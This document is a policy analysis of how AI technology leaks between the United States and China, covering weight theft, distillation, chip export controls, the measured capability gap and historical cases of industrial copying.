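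The United States, which is behind in batteries and easy to enter, has also lost battery technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Resident of China Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* describes how Klaus Pflugbeil stole trade secrets from his employer and later used them in a business he co-owned in China, which sold battery-making technology. He was caught trying to pass some of the secrets to an undercover American agent. The department's *Resident of China Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* adds that he made more than $1.3 million from secrets belonging to a leading American electric vehicle company.

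These cases are only moderate evidence that theft follows from weak security. Even though China leads the industry, a Korean battery casing or an American production method may be better than its Chinese equivalent, in which case the thief was still stealing from whoever was ahead in that technology. Such cases may also be overrepresented because American and South Korean prosecutors publicise them.

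Chinese authorities also publicise some thefts from Chinese companies. Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026) reports that a foreign metals company bribed a manager at a Chinese rare-earth producer for seven classified items. The items covered reserves and prices, not refining methods. In a second case, a former engineer gave a Chinese chip company's core production processes to a foreign organisation. China is behind in chips and guards its chip technology, so neither a lead nor weak security would have predicted that leak.

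The battery industry is not a conclusive test of how well China protects its technology, because CATL will sell Ford technology that Ford would otherwise have to steal. Releasing AI models such as Kimi K3 similarly reduces the need for theft. A leader's security is only really tested when it stops both selling its technology and giving it away.

### Leaders tighten security because they lead

The effects of being ahead and of weak security are hard to separate, partly because a lead can affect how closely a country guards its technology. Britain passed its bans once foreigners were collecting its technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the July 2025 battery rules as a sign that China is confident it leads the world. The same probably applies to the American labs that used to publish their training methods and now keep them secret.

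Comparisons between countries can therefore make effective security look useless. Rich households are more likely to install burglar alarms and also more attractive to burglars, so houses with alarms could suffer more break-ins even if the alarms work. Similarly, leading countries with strong security may lose more technology than followers with weak security, even when the security helps. A fair comparison would look at two leaders with different levels of security, or at one leader before and after it improved its security.

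Restricting access to a model can also increase the temptation to steal it. In April 2026 testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) pointed out that China did not then have access to Anthropic's Mythos and would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. He added that AI companies' lists of thousands of undisclosed software flaws made the companies even more enticing targets.

A country in the lead doesn't always close off its technology, however. British machine makers wanted foreign customers, and Parliament let them export in 1843, while Britain was still ahead. Alibaba and Moonshot could press for the same freedom.

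### If China took a clear lead in AI

If theft follows from being ahead, leakage would reverse soon after China took the lead. American agencies and companies would start trying to steal Chinese models, and Chinese labs would lose interest in most American ones. If theft follows from weak security, American secrets would keep leaking, few Chinese secrets would leak to the US, and China's lead would last as long as its own research could sustain it.

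The two probably work together, since a thief needs both something worth taking and a way in. A rough measure of the temptation is:

expected gain per attempt = chance of success × months of progress gained

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese attempts to steal from American labs succeed half the time and American attempts to steal from Chinese labs succeed one time in ten. While the United States is eight months ahead, a Chinese attempt gains four months on average and an American attempt gains nothing. If China were eight months ahead instead, an American attempt would gain 0.8 months on average and a Chinese attempt would gain nothing. Leakage would reverse direction, but each attempt would yield a fifth as much. American agencies could compensate by trying more often, and seven independent attempts would give them slightly better than even odds of at least one success. But attempts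 are rarely independent, because a failed one alerts the target.

America's lead explains why distillation campaigns from China target American models, even though companies in both countries sell access to their models. It also explains why the distillers are so determined. Just Security cites OpenAI's account to a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

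But being behind does not explain why China stands out. European and South Korean labs also trail American ones, yet a White House memorandum quoted by CNAS describes the distillers as "principally based in China". This may be partly because labs elsewhere can buy access openly and attract less suspicion, and partly because China has more labs able to use what they collect.

A country's security posture explains how easily its technology gets out better than its lead does. Linwei Ding copied files at Google for about a year, and American companies cannot keep an engineer from leaving the country. Security posture may also explain why American agencies know less about Chinese labs than they would like, though those agencies were also slow to make AI a priority.

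The claim that theft follows from being ahead would be much weaker if China led clearly for a year or two, kept its best models closed, and AI secrets still leaked mainly out of the United States. The claim that theft follows from weak security would be weaker if American developers matched closed Chinese models much faster than their own research could explain. It would also be weaker if American labs became able to stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence service and Chinese developers still obtained American technology just as quickly.

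Researchers can gather some evidence without waiting for another country to take the lead. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, while other American providers sell models of similar quality with different defences. If distillers moved to the provider with the weakest defences, weak security would determine which company they copied, even if they chose American companies because of the American lead.

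## How chip export controls change what stolen weights are worth

A lab's security affects how soon a rival gets a copy of its model, but the rival's chips mostly determine what it can do with the copy. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China. Stolen weights are as good as the originals, but every answer takes computing time, so a country with a seventh of the computing power can run the model only about a seventh as much.

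### Running a copy

The chips that run a model have to hold all its weights in memory at once. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, which the American government has allowed some Chinese companies to buy, has 141 gigabytes. Eight of them, the usual number in a server, can hold the model and leave 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the number of chips to four, with some loss of quality. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the think tank CEPA, would need three eight-chip servers at one byte per parameter.

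One copy of the model can serve many users because the chips can read the weights once and apply them to dozens of requests. A small team of hackers might need only one server, while a popular chatbot or a large research programme needs thousands.

The thief also needs software that fits the hardware. With Nvidia chips, its engineers could probably adapt the free programs that already run open-weight models. Chinese chips take more work. Their makers can tune them to published weights, as Cheung and Wang noted, but only engineers who know about the theft could do that for a stolen model.

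Memory is a smaller problem than speed for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would hold the trillion-parameter model with room to spare. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. At that ratio, matching a server with eight Nvidia chips would take about 32 Huawei chips.

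### How many copies each country could run

Estimates of China's computing power differ widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That gives China about 14% as much as the United States, whereas Liang told investors the figure was 5%. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a much higher estimate from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gave China 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. However, Wu seems to have counted ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

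Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records, so its figures suit this question best. They show that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their total performance, since many of its chips are weaker models. The gap is growing, and the United States acquired 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has computing power equal to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so for a rough count of copies, eight H100 equivalents can run one copy of the trillion-parameter model.

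| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | 72% | 10% |
| H100 equivalents | 14.4 million | 2 million |
| Copies, at eight per copy | 1.8 million | 250,000 |

Both countries also use their chips for training and for other models, so neither could run this many copies in practice. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock grows 3.3 times a year. The ratio of about seven to one is more reliable than either total. With 250,000 copies each handling 50 tasks at once, China could still have 12.5 million tasks running.

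The computing power that one project can gather matters more than the national total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced computing power at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If the Chinese government pooled half of China's 10% share in one project, that project would match the low end of OpenAI's range. But the Chinese companies that gave up their chips would have less computing power to serve their customers.

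### Research with equal weights and a fifth of the chips

Suppose China stole the best American model and had a fifth of America's computing power for AI research, somewhat more than Epoch AI's figures suggest. Its AI agents would be as able as the American ones, but it could run fewer of them and test fewer of their ideas. A simple way to express this is:

follower's speed ÷ leader's speed = (1/5)ᵃ

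The exponent a measures how strongly research speed depends on computing power. If it is 1, a fifth of the chips gives a fifth of the speed, and if it is 0, chips make no difference. In this table, the two sides are level on the day of the theft, and the last column gives the gap a year later in months of the leader's progress.

| a | Follower's speed | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.6 months |
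| 0.5 | 45% | 6.6 months |
| 0.3 | 62% | 4.6 months |

Nobody knows the right value of a, and it may change as AI agents do more of the research. But at any of these values, the benefit of a single theft disappears within months. If the follower can get each new model within three months, the American lead stays at three months or less, however few chips China has. Chip controls therefore lengthen the natural lead but don't change this three-month limit.

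The theft would still help the follower a great deal. If a is 0.5 and the stolen model makes research five times faster, as in Banerjee's illustration, the follower would go from 45% to about 224% of the leader's unaided speed, while the leader works at 500%.

### Training avoided and use allowed

Scarce chips make stolen weights less useful, because the thief can run fewer copies. They also make training harder to afford, so a thief who can skip it saves more. Both effects appear in a simple sum:

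value of stolen weights = training cost avoided + value of the use its chips allow

The first term is the computing time the follower would have spent training an equal model, multiplied by what that time is worth to it. The second is the extra value the follower gets from its chips by running the stolen model instead of its own model. The second term covers only the months before the follower's own equal model would have been ready, so that the same benefit isn't counted twice.

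Suppose, using invented numbers, that training an equal model would take 100,000 chips for four months, or 400,000 chip-months. Stealing the weights gives the follower the model six months early, and the model makes each chip a quarter more valuable during those six months. Export controls cut the follower's stock from a million chips to 200,000, and the shortage triples the value of using one chip for a month.

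| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Worth of a chip-month | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Training cost avoided | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Value of use | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Value of the stolen weights | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

In this example, the controls make theft slightly more attractive. If the shortage only doubled the value of a chip-month, the stolen weights would be worth $2.8 billion, and the controls would make theft less attractive. Theft is equally attractive with or without the controls when a chip-month is worth about $5,400.

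Most of the value of stolen weights comes from avoiding a training run when that run would tie up much of the follower's chip stock, as it would for most Chinese labs. Most of the value comes from using the model when the follower has plenty of chips, or when the stolen model is far better than its own, like the research model in Banerjee's illustration. If the follower could never have trained an equal model, the theft saves it no training compute, and all the value comes from using the model over a much longer period.

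The value of stolen weights also depends on the type of chip a country has. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet American export limits. It has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but more memory and faster memory access. Training depends mainly on computing speed, while running a model often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory. A country with many H20s could run a stolen model fairly well but would struggle to train the next one, and both of these would make stolen weights more valuable to it.

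Distillation also saves training time. CNAS notes that it spares Chinese developers' chips because American machines generate the data. This direct saving is small. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token, so if the American model had 100 billion active parameters, a thousand H100s working at a fifth of full speed could generate 300 billion tokens, near the top of the range for MiniMax, in about four days. The larger saving comes from the failed attempts that the student model no longer has to make during reinforcement learning.

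### What the United States allows and what China will buy

American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher (2025) recounts that the government halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. It then agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January for exporting advanced chips to China. The bureau considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and presumes it will refuse anything better, including the newer Blackwell chips. The limits cover both computing speed and memory speed, so they restrict running models as well as training them. A seller may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships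 to American customers. An American laboratory must test the chips first, and the seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders. CNAS (2026) reported in May that chip production now limits how fast developers in the United States can expand.

Few of these chips reached China at first, largely because its government did not want them. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). In July a commerce official still called the quantity very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government let in the first deliveries, which went to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026) says in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case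 import licenses* that most of them must stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, enough for 10,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. In November the company said it had stopped these shipments. By then China had already been refusing most deliveries. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise said the Chinese government would rather build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

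China's shortage of computing power is therefore partly its own choice, and it also reflects lower spending. The four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts together invested under $40 billion, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. Lifting the controls would narrow the gap but probably would not close it.

Huawei cannot yet make up the difference. Liang told investors that limited production capacity was still holding Chinese chips back, even as their software improved. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

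### Smuggled and rented chips

Lohn says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and cites a case in which the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert such chips. The largest current suspicion concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. A ChinaTechNews commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), estimates that China has $10 billion of restricted chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 330,000 chips, enough to run about 40,000 copies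 of the trillion-parameter model.

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily than they could smuggle them. American rules already required a licence to send these chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June, but such a company could rent time on chips someone else owned. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. An export lawyer thinks this training may have happened in data centres outside China.

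The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Since 19 November, a seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there can avoid the requirement.

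A Chinese lab that runs a stolen model on rented chips risks discovery, because the foreign operator of the data centre, or an American agency watching it, might find the file and trace it to the lab that trained it. Chinese labs can rent chips to train their own models without that risk. If the new rule works, it will probably limit training more than the use of stolen weights, which would give Chinese labs more reason to steal them.

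The rule might not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes American policy as divided between a deal with China and strict enforcement, and predicts an outcome between the two.

### Whether chip controls can replace security

If the follower can run only a few copies of a stolen model, the theft harms the leader less, so a government might conclude that strong chip controls let it spend less on securing weights. To test this, suppose the leader's model does twice as much useful work per chip as the follower's, and controls leave the follower with a fifth of the leader's chips. The table shows how many times more work the leader's AI does than the follower's.

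| | Controls hold | No controls, equal chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secure | 10 times | 2 times |
| Weights stolen | 5 times | Equal |

A government can stay at least four times ahead of a rival with chip controls alone, but to stay eight times ahead it must also protect its model weights from theft. Chip controls do little to keep a dangerous capability out of the rival's hands entirely, because the rival needs only one copy of the weights.

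Securing model weights makes chip controls more effective, because a rival that cannot steal a model needs chips to train one. But chip controls can make the weights harder to secure by giving the rival more reason to attack. CNAS lists industrial espionage and distillation among China's ways around its chip shortage. A government that tightens chip controls should expect more attempts to steal the labs' weights, unless the rival has too few chips to make much use of them.

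Hacking is the clearest case where a few copies of a model are enough. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real victims. Running twenty separate copies of the trillion-parameter model would take 160 H200s, worth about $5 million, and a single copy could probably do all twenty jobs. No realistic chip control would keep 160 chips from an intelligence service, but searching all of a country's software for flaws would take far more.

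The controls also weaken as models need less computing power. If the computing power needed to run models halves every eight months, as it does for training, and China's stock of chips grows as fast as the world's, the amount China can run will grow about ninefold each year. A country with a fifth of America's chips could then run today's American workload about nine months from now. The United States would be running a much larger workload by then, so the controls would keep China behind but wouldn't keep any particular use out of reach for long. China's stock has probably grown more slowly than the world's, which would lengthen the delay.

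A stolen model might also help China make better chips. The quickest gain would probably come from software. If the model wrote programs that raised a Huawei chip from a quarter of an Nvidia chip's performance to a third, Huawei's existing chips would do a third more work without new factories. Better chip designs would take longer to help because production is the bottleneck, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Lohn notes that keeping the most advanced chip-making machines running also takes decades of knowledge, most of it in engineers' heads. But he adds that companies are now writing this knowledge down so that AI agents can use it, which means it could be stolen too.

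## What imitation saves and whether it keeps the imitator behind

Copying saves a follower time and money, but a follower that only copies may never build the skills it needs to lead. Leakage would then help China keep up with the United States but not overtake it. However, American textile makers began by copying British machines and caught up within a few decades.

### The price of imitation

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected figures from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted everything a competitor would have to spend to bring out its own version, from research and prototypes to plant and the start of production. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40%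 or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had know-how that its competitors lacked.

How far a follower lags also depends on when the follower starts. If a product took 20 months to develop, an imitator that starts on launch day needs 14 months to match it. Chinese AI developers usually match American models sooner than that, probably because they are already working on the same problems when a new American model comes out.

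Cohen and Levinthal explained why even free knowledge is costly to use, in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), and *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply what others have discovered, and they argued that a firm builds it largely by doing research of its own. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

knowledge gained = own research + a × (s × rivals' research + public research)

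Here s is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, and a is the firm's absorptive capacity, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the firm's own research. Suppose rivals do 100 units of research, half of it leaks, and there is no public research. A firm with an absorptive capacity of 0.1 gains 5 units from the leak, and one with 0.8 gains 40.

Leakage therefore helps strong followers such as Moonshot the most. The model also implies that leaks need not discourage a follower's own research, because that research helps the firm understand what leaks, and this ability is more valuable when there is more to learn from rivals.

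### What a follower in AI avoids

A fast follower lets a rival pay for discovery, then reproduces the result quickly and cheaply. In AI, the follower's first advantage is knowing that the result is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $100 million, would be worth $400 million if it worked, and has a 20% chance of working. It would lose $20 million on average, so a careful lab would not try it. Once a rival has shown that it works, a lab confident of repeating the result can expect to gain $300 million, even if the rival doesn't explain how.

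OpenAI's o1 was a demonstration of this kind. Several labs followed with reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

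A follower can also avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. This is potentially the largest saving, because AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. Chinese labs seem to avoid only some of these failures, since Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this, because a lab that has not run its own experiments may not know how to make a rival's method work. Even a lab that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving its models.

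Third, imitation saves the cost of creating data. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, argues that this is the main reason for adversarial distillation. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax lack good data, and one team that tried Chinese data vendors found the quality poor. Labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business, so Interconnected expected them to need distillation much less, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them doing it. In September, however, Anthropic named Alibaba as the source of the largest campaign it had found, so even labs with plenty of data are evidently still tempted to distill.

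### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take the follower's best score today and look up when the leader first reached it, so the measured gap depends on which tests they use.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. On this scale, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The best Chinese model was always at least four months behind, and the gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

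CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates a model's ability and the difficulty of each question together, as examiners do for students. Its tests include some that developers cannot see in advance. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cover only cybersecurity.

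| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
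| Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results because nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier.

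A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a single measurement depends partly on where the follower is in its release cycle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

The choice of tests matters more. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the results DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. On a public set of science questions, it scored 90%, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open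 models may tune them more for public tests, or distillation may pass on the skills those tests measure better than other skills.

Kimi K3 was an exception in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work, meeting 51% of the marking criteria to Fable 5's 56%. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that a US lead of six to 12 months had disappeared. The other measurements don't support such a sudden change, but they suggest the gap was shorter in 2026 than the seven-month average for earlier years. Three to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap in late 2026. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so the gap between the labs' internal models could be longer.

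### Why a steady gap does not measure copying

It is tempting to conclude from a fairly steady gap that Chinese labs copy each American model and take a few months to do it. But two countries that never copied from each other could also stay a fixed distance apart. If a model's ability depends on computing power and the quality of methods, and both grow at the same rate in each country, then:

lag in years = log(computing disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly growth)

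World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, and better methods make that computing nearly three times as effective each year, for a combined growth of roughly nine times a year. At that rate, a country with equally good methods and a tenth of the computing power would stay a little over 12 months behind with no theft. Epoch AI similarly guesses that the capability gap has changed little because the computing gap has changed little.

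In this calculation, a seven-month lag corresponds to only a 3.6-fold disadvantage in computing power. If Chinese labs really have a tenth of the computing power, something else is making up the remaining factor of nearly three. Distillation could explain it, since Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a computing gap several-fold. The size of the gap is not enough to tell whether the explanation is distillation, more efficient methods, a concentration on fewer projects, or tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities.

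A better test would be a stall in American progress. A lab that only copied would then stop at the American level, while one with its own ideas would go past it. There has been no general stall, but Chinese companies may already lead in some fields. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that video generators from Kuaishou and ByteDance significantly outperform those of OpenAI and Google. The Chinese companies cannot have copied that advantage from American models that lack it.

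Graylin, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, also disputes the idea that copying explains most Chinese progress. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that Chinese universities educate about half of all AI researchers. These figures make it implausible that Chinese labs depend on theft for everything. They are weaker evidence about frontier research, where a few unpublished methods may matter more than thousands of papers.

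### East German spies and Soviet computers

The best measurement of what stolen technology does for an economy comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used a surviving database from the foreign branch of the Stasi, the East German secret police. It lists almost 190,000 pieces of information from informants, with keywords that let the two economists assign each piece to an industry. They checked whether the gap with West Germany in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) narrowed more in industries that had received more information.

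The gap narrowed more in those industries. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to the West German level gained most, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

The 2017 working paper also found that espionage crowded out ordinary research and development. Industries that received more stolen knowledge invested less in producing their own. Espionage still made East German industry more productive than it would otherwise have been, but also less inventive, and it remained far behind West German industry. The cause is uncertain because planners may have sent spies after technologies on which they had already decided to spend less.

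Soviet computing is the usual example of copying that keeps the imitator behind. In the 1960s Soviet engineers designed several incompatible families of computers, including the BESM-6, a fast scientific machine. At the end of the decade, officials decided to base a common line for the whole Soviet bloc on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Machines that ran IBM's programs would give the bloc a huge library of software it didn't have to write.

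Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, opposed the Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation, and the line followed IBM's designs until the end of the Soviet Union. Engineers could not depart far from those designs without losing the ability to run IBM's software, which was the reason for copying them.

Bad manufacturing explains much of how far Soviet computing fell behind, though critics blame the decision to copy IBM. Soviet factories made unreliable chips and had little reason to please their customers, which would have hurt any design. The Elbrus computers, which Soviet engineers still designed themselves, also suffered from poor components. Copying IBM probably did set the direction in which Soviet computing developed.

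### When the original is too complex

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons has become harder as weapons have become more complex. After Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, Germany built comparable ships within a few years, despite British secrecy. China had far better access to foreign technology and apparently stole a great deal by hacking, yet they judged that it was still struggling to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They stress how many parts now have to work together. The F-4 fighter of the late 1950s ran on about a thousand lines of software, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. Most of the knowledge needed to make such a system work is held by large organisations as experience, which can't be stolen by copying files.

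China's comparable fighter, the J-20, first flew with Russian engines, which supports the argument that complexity makes advanced weapons hard to copy. China has since fitted its own engines, so complexity delayed the copy more than it prevented it.

The argument hardly applies to stolen weights, because a thief can copy the file without understanding it. It applies better to training the next model, which takes experienced teams, software that works across thousands of chips, and many decisions that nobody writes down.

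### Imitators that overtook

Several countries began as imitators and later took the lead. Japanese companies licensed the transistor from the United States in the 1950s, and by the mid-1980s they sold more memory chips than American companies did. Samsung then overtook the Japanese companies in a similar way. In 1983 it bought the design of a memory chip from the American company Micron, and it hired engineers with American experience to work alongside its team in Korea. Each generation of its chips came closer to the leaders' than the last. In 1992 it developed a 64-megabit memory chip ahead of its Japanese competitors, and it soon became the world's largest maker of memory chips.

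China's railway ministry did something similar. From 2004 it bought high-speed trains from foreign companies on condition that they taught Chinese manufacturers to build them. By 2017 trains designed in China were running at 350 kilometres an hour, and China now has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined.

The Chinese battery industry also started with licences. ATL, the company CATL grew out of, licensed a battery from Bell Labs in the United States, then found that it swelled after repeated charging. ATL's engineers changed the electrolyte until the swelling stopped, which a company that could only follow instructions could not have done.

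Chinese AI labs have made advances of this kind too. While a model writes, the chips store intermediate results for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses these results, and reported that they took up 93% less memory than in its previous large model. A lab short of chips can therefore serve many more users with the same hardware.

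The same year, DeepSeek described a cheaper method of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The student model makes several attempts at a problem, and training rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual method at the time needed a second large model to predict the scores, but GRPO doesn't. DeepSeek published both ideas before OpenAI released o1, so it did not take them from that model. American researchers, including the team behind Olmo 3, have since adopted GRPO.

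Moonshot's contribution looks more like ATL's. In 2024, an American researcher published Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot's engineers modified it to stay stable while training a trillion-parameter model. Still, Epoch AI notes that many of the biggest innovations, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. It doubts that labs with less computing power can find new methods faster than labs with more, because testing an idea at scale takes so many chips.

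### When copying becomes a ladder or a trap

Copying seems to help a follower overtake the leader when the follower also does research, can depart from the original, and has customers or competitors who expose bad products.

| | Own research | Freedom to change the design | Pressure from customers or competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Some, outside the main line | Little, without losing IBM's software | Weak |
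| Samsung's memory chips | Heavy | Wide | Strong |
| Chinese high-speed trains | Heavy | Wide, after the first licensed models | One state buyer, two suppliers until 2015 |
| Chinese AI labs | Heavy at the leading labs | Wide | Strong |

By these criteria, Chinese AI labs are much more like Samsung than like the Soviet computer industry. They compete fiercely with one another, and customers can switch models in minutes. They are also free to change what they copy, because no library of software ties them to an American design.

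The pace of change makes it harder for imitators to catch up. Samsung could aim at the next generation of a chip because everyone in the industry knew where the technology was heading. Closed American models keep making new tasks possible, and Lambert says in Interconnects that this leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he suggests that closed labs could gain a further edge by training directly on feedback from their users. An imitator can't copy that from the outside, though a Chinese lab with many users of its own could do the same.

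Interconnected has suggested letting some distillation continue in order to keep a rival behind, arguing that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. That is roughly true of a student that imitates every answer, but developers select which answers to train on. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem 30% of the time. In eight attempts it succeeds at least once 94% of the time, and a student trained only on the correct solutions could do better on such problems than the teacher does in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. Interconnected concedes that the people doing the training also learn, and may surpass those they copied.

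A lab that came to rely on distillation could still fall further behind if it lost access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one lab only copies and stays six months behind the leader, but could progress at just 30% of the leader's speed on its own. A second lab does more of its own research and stays seven months behind, but could progress at 70% of the leader's speed alone. The first lab looks stronger while both have access, but a year after both lose it, the first is 14.4 months behind and the second 10.6.

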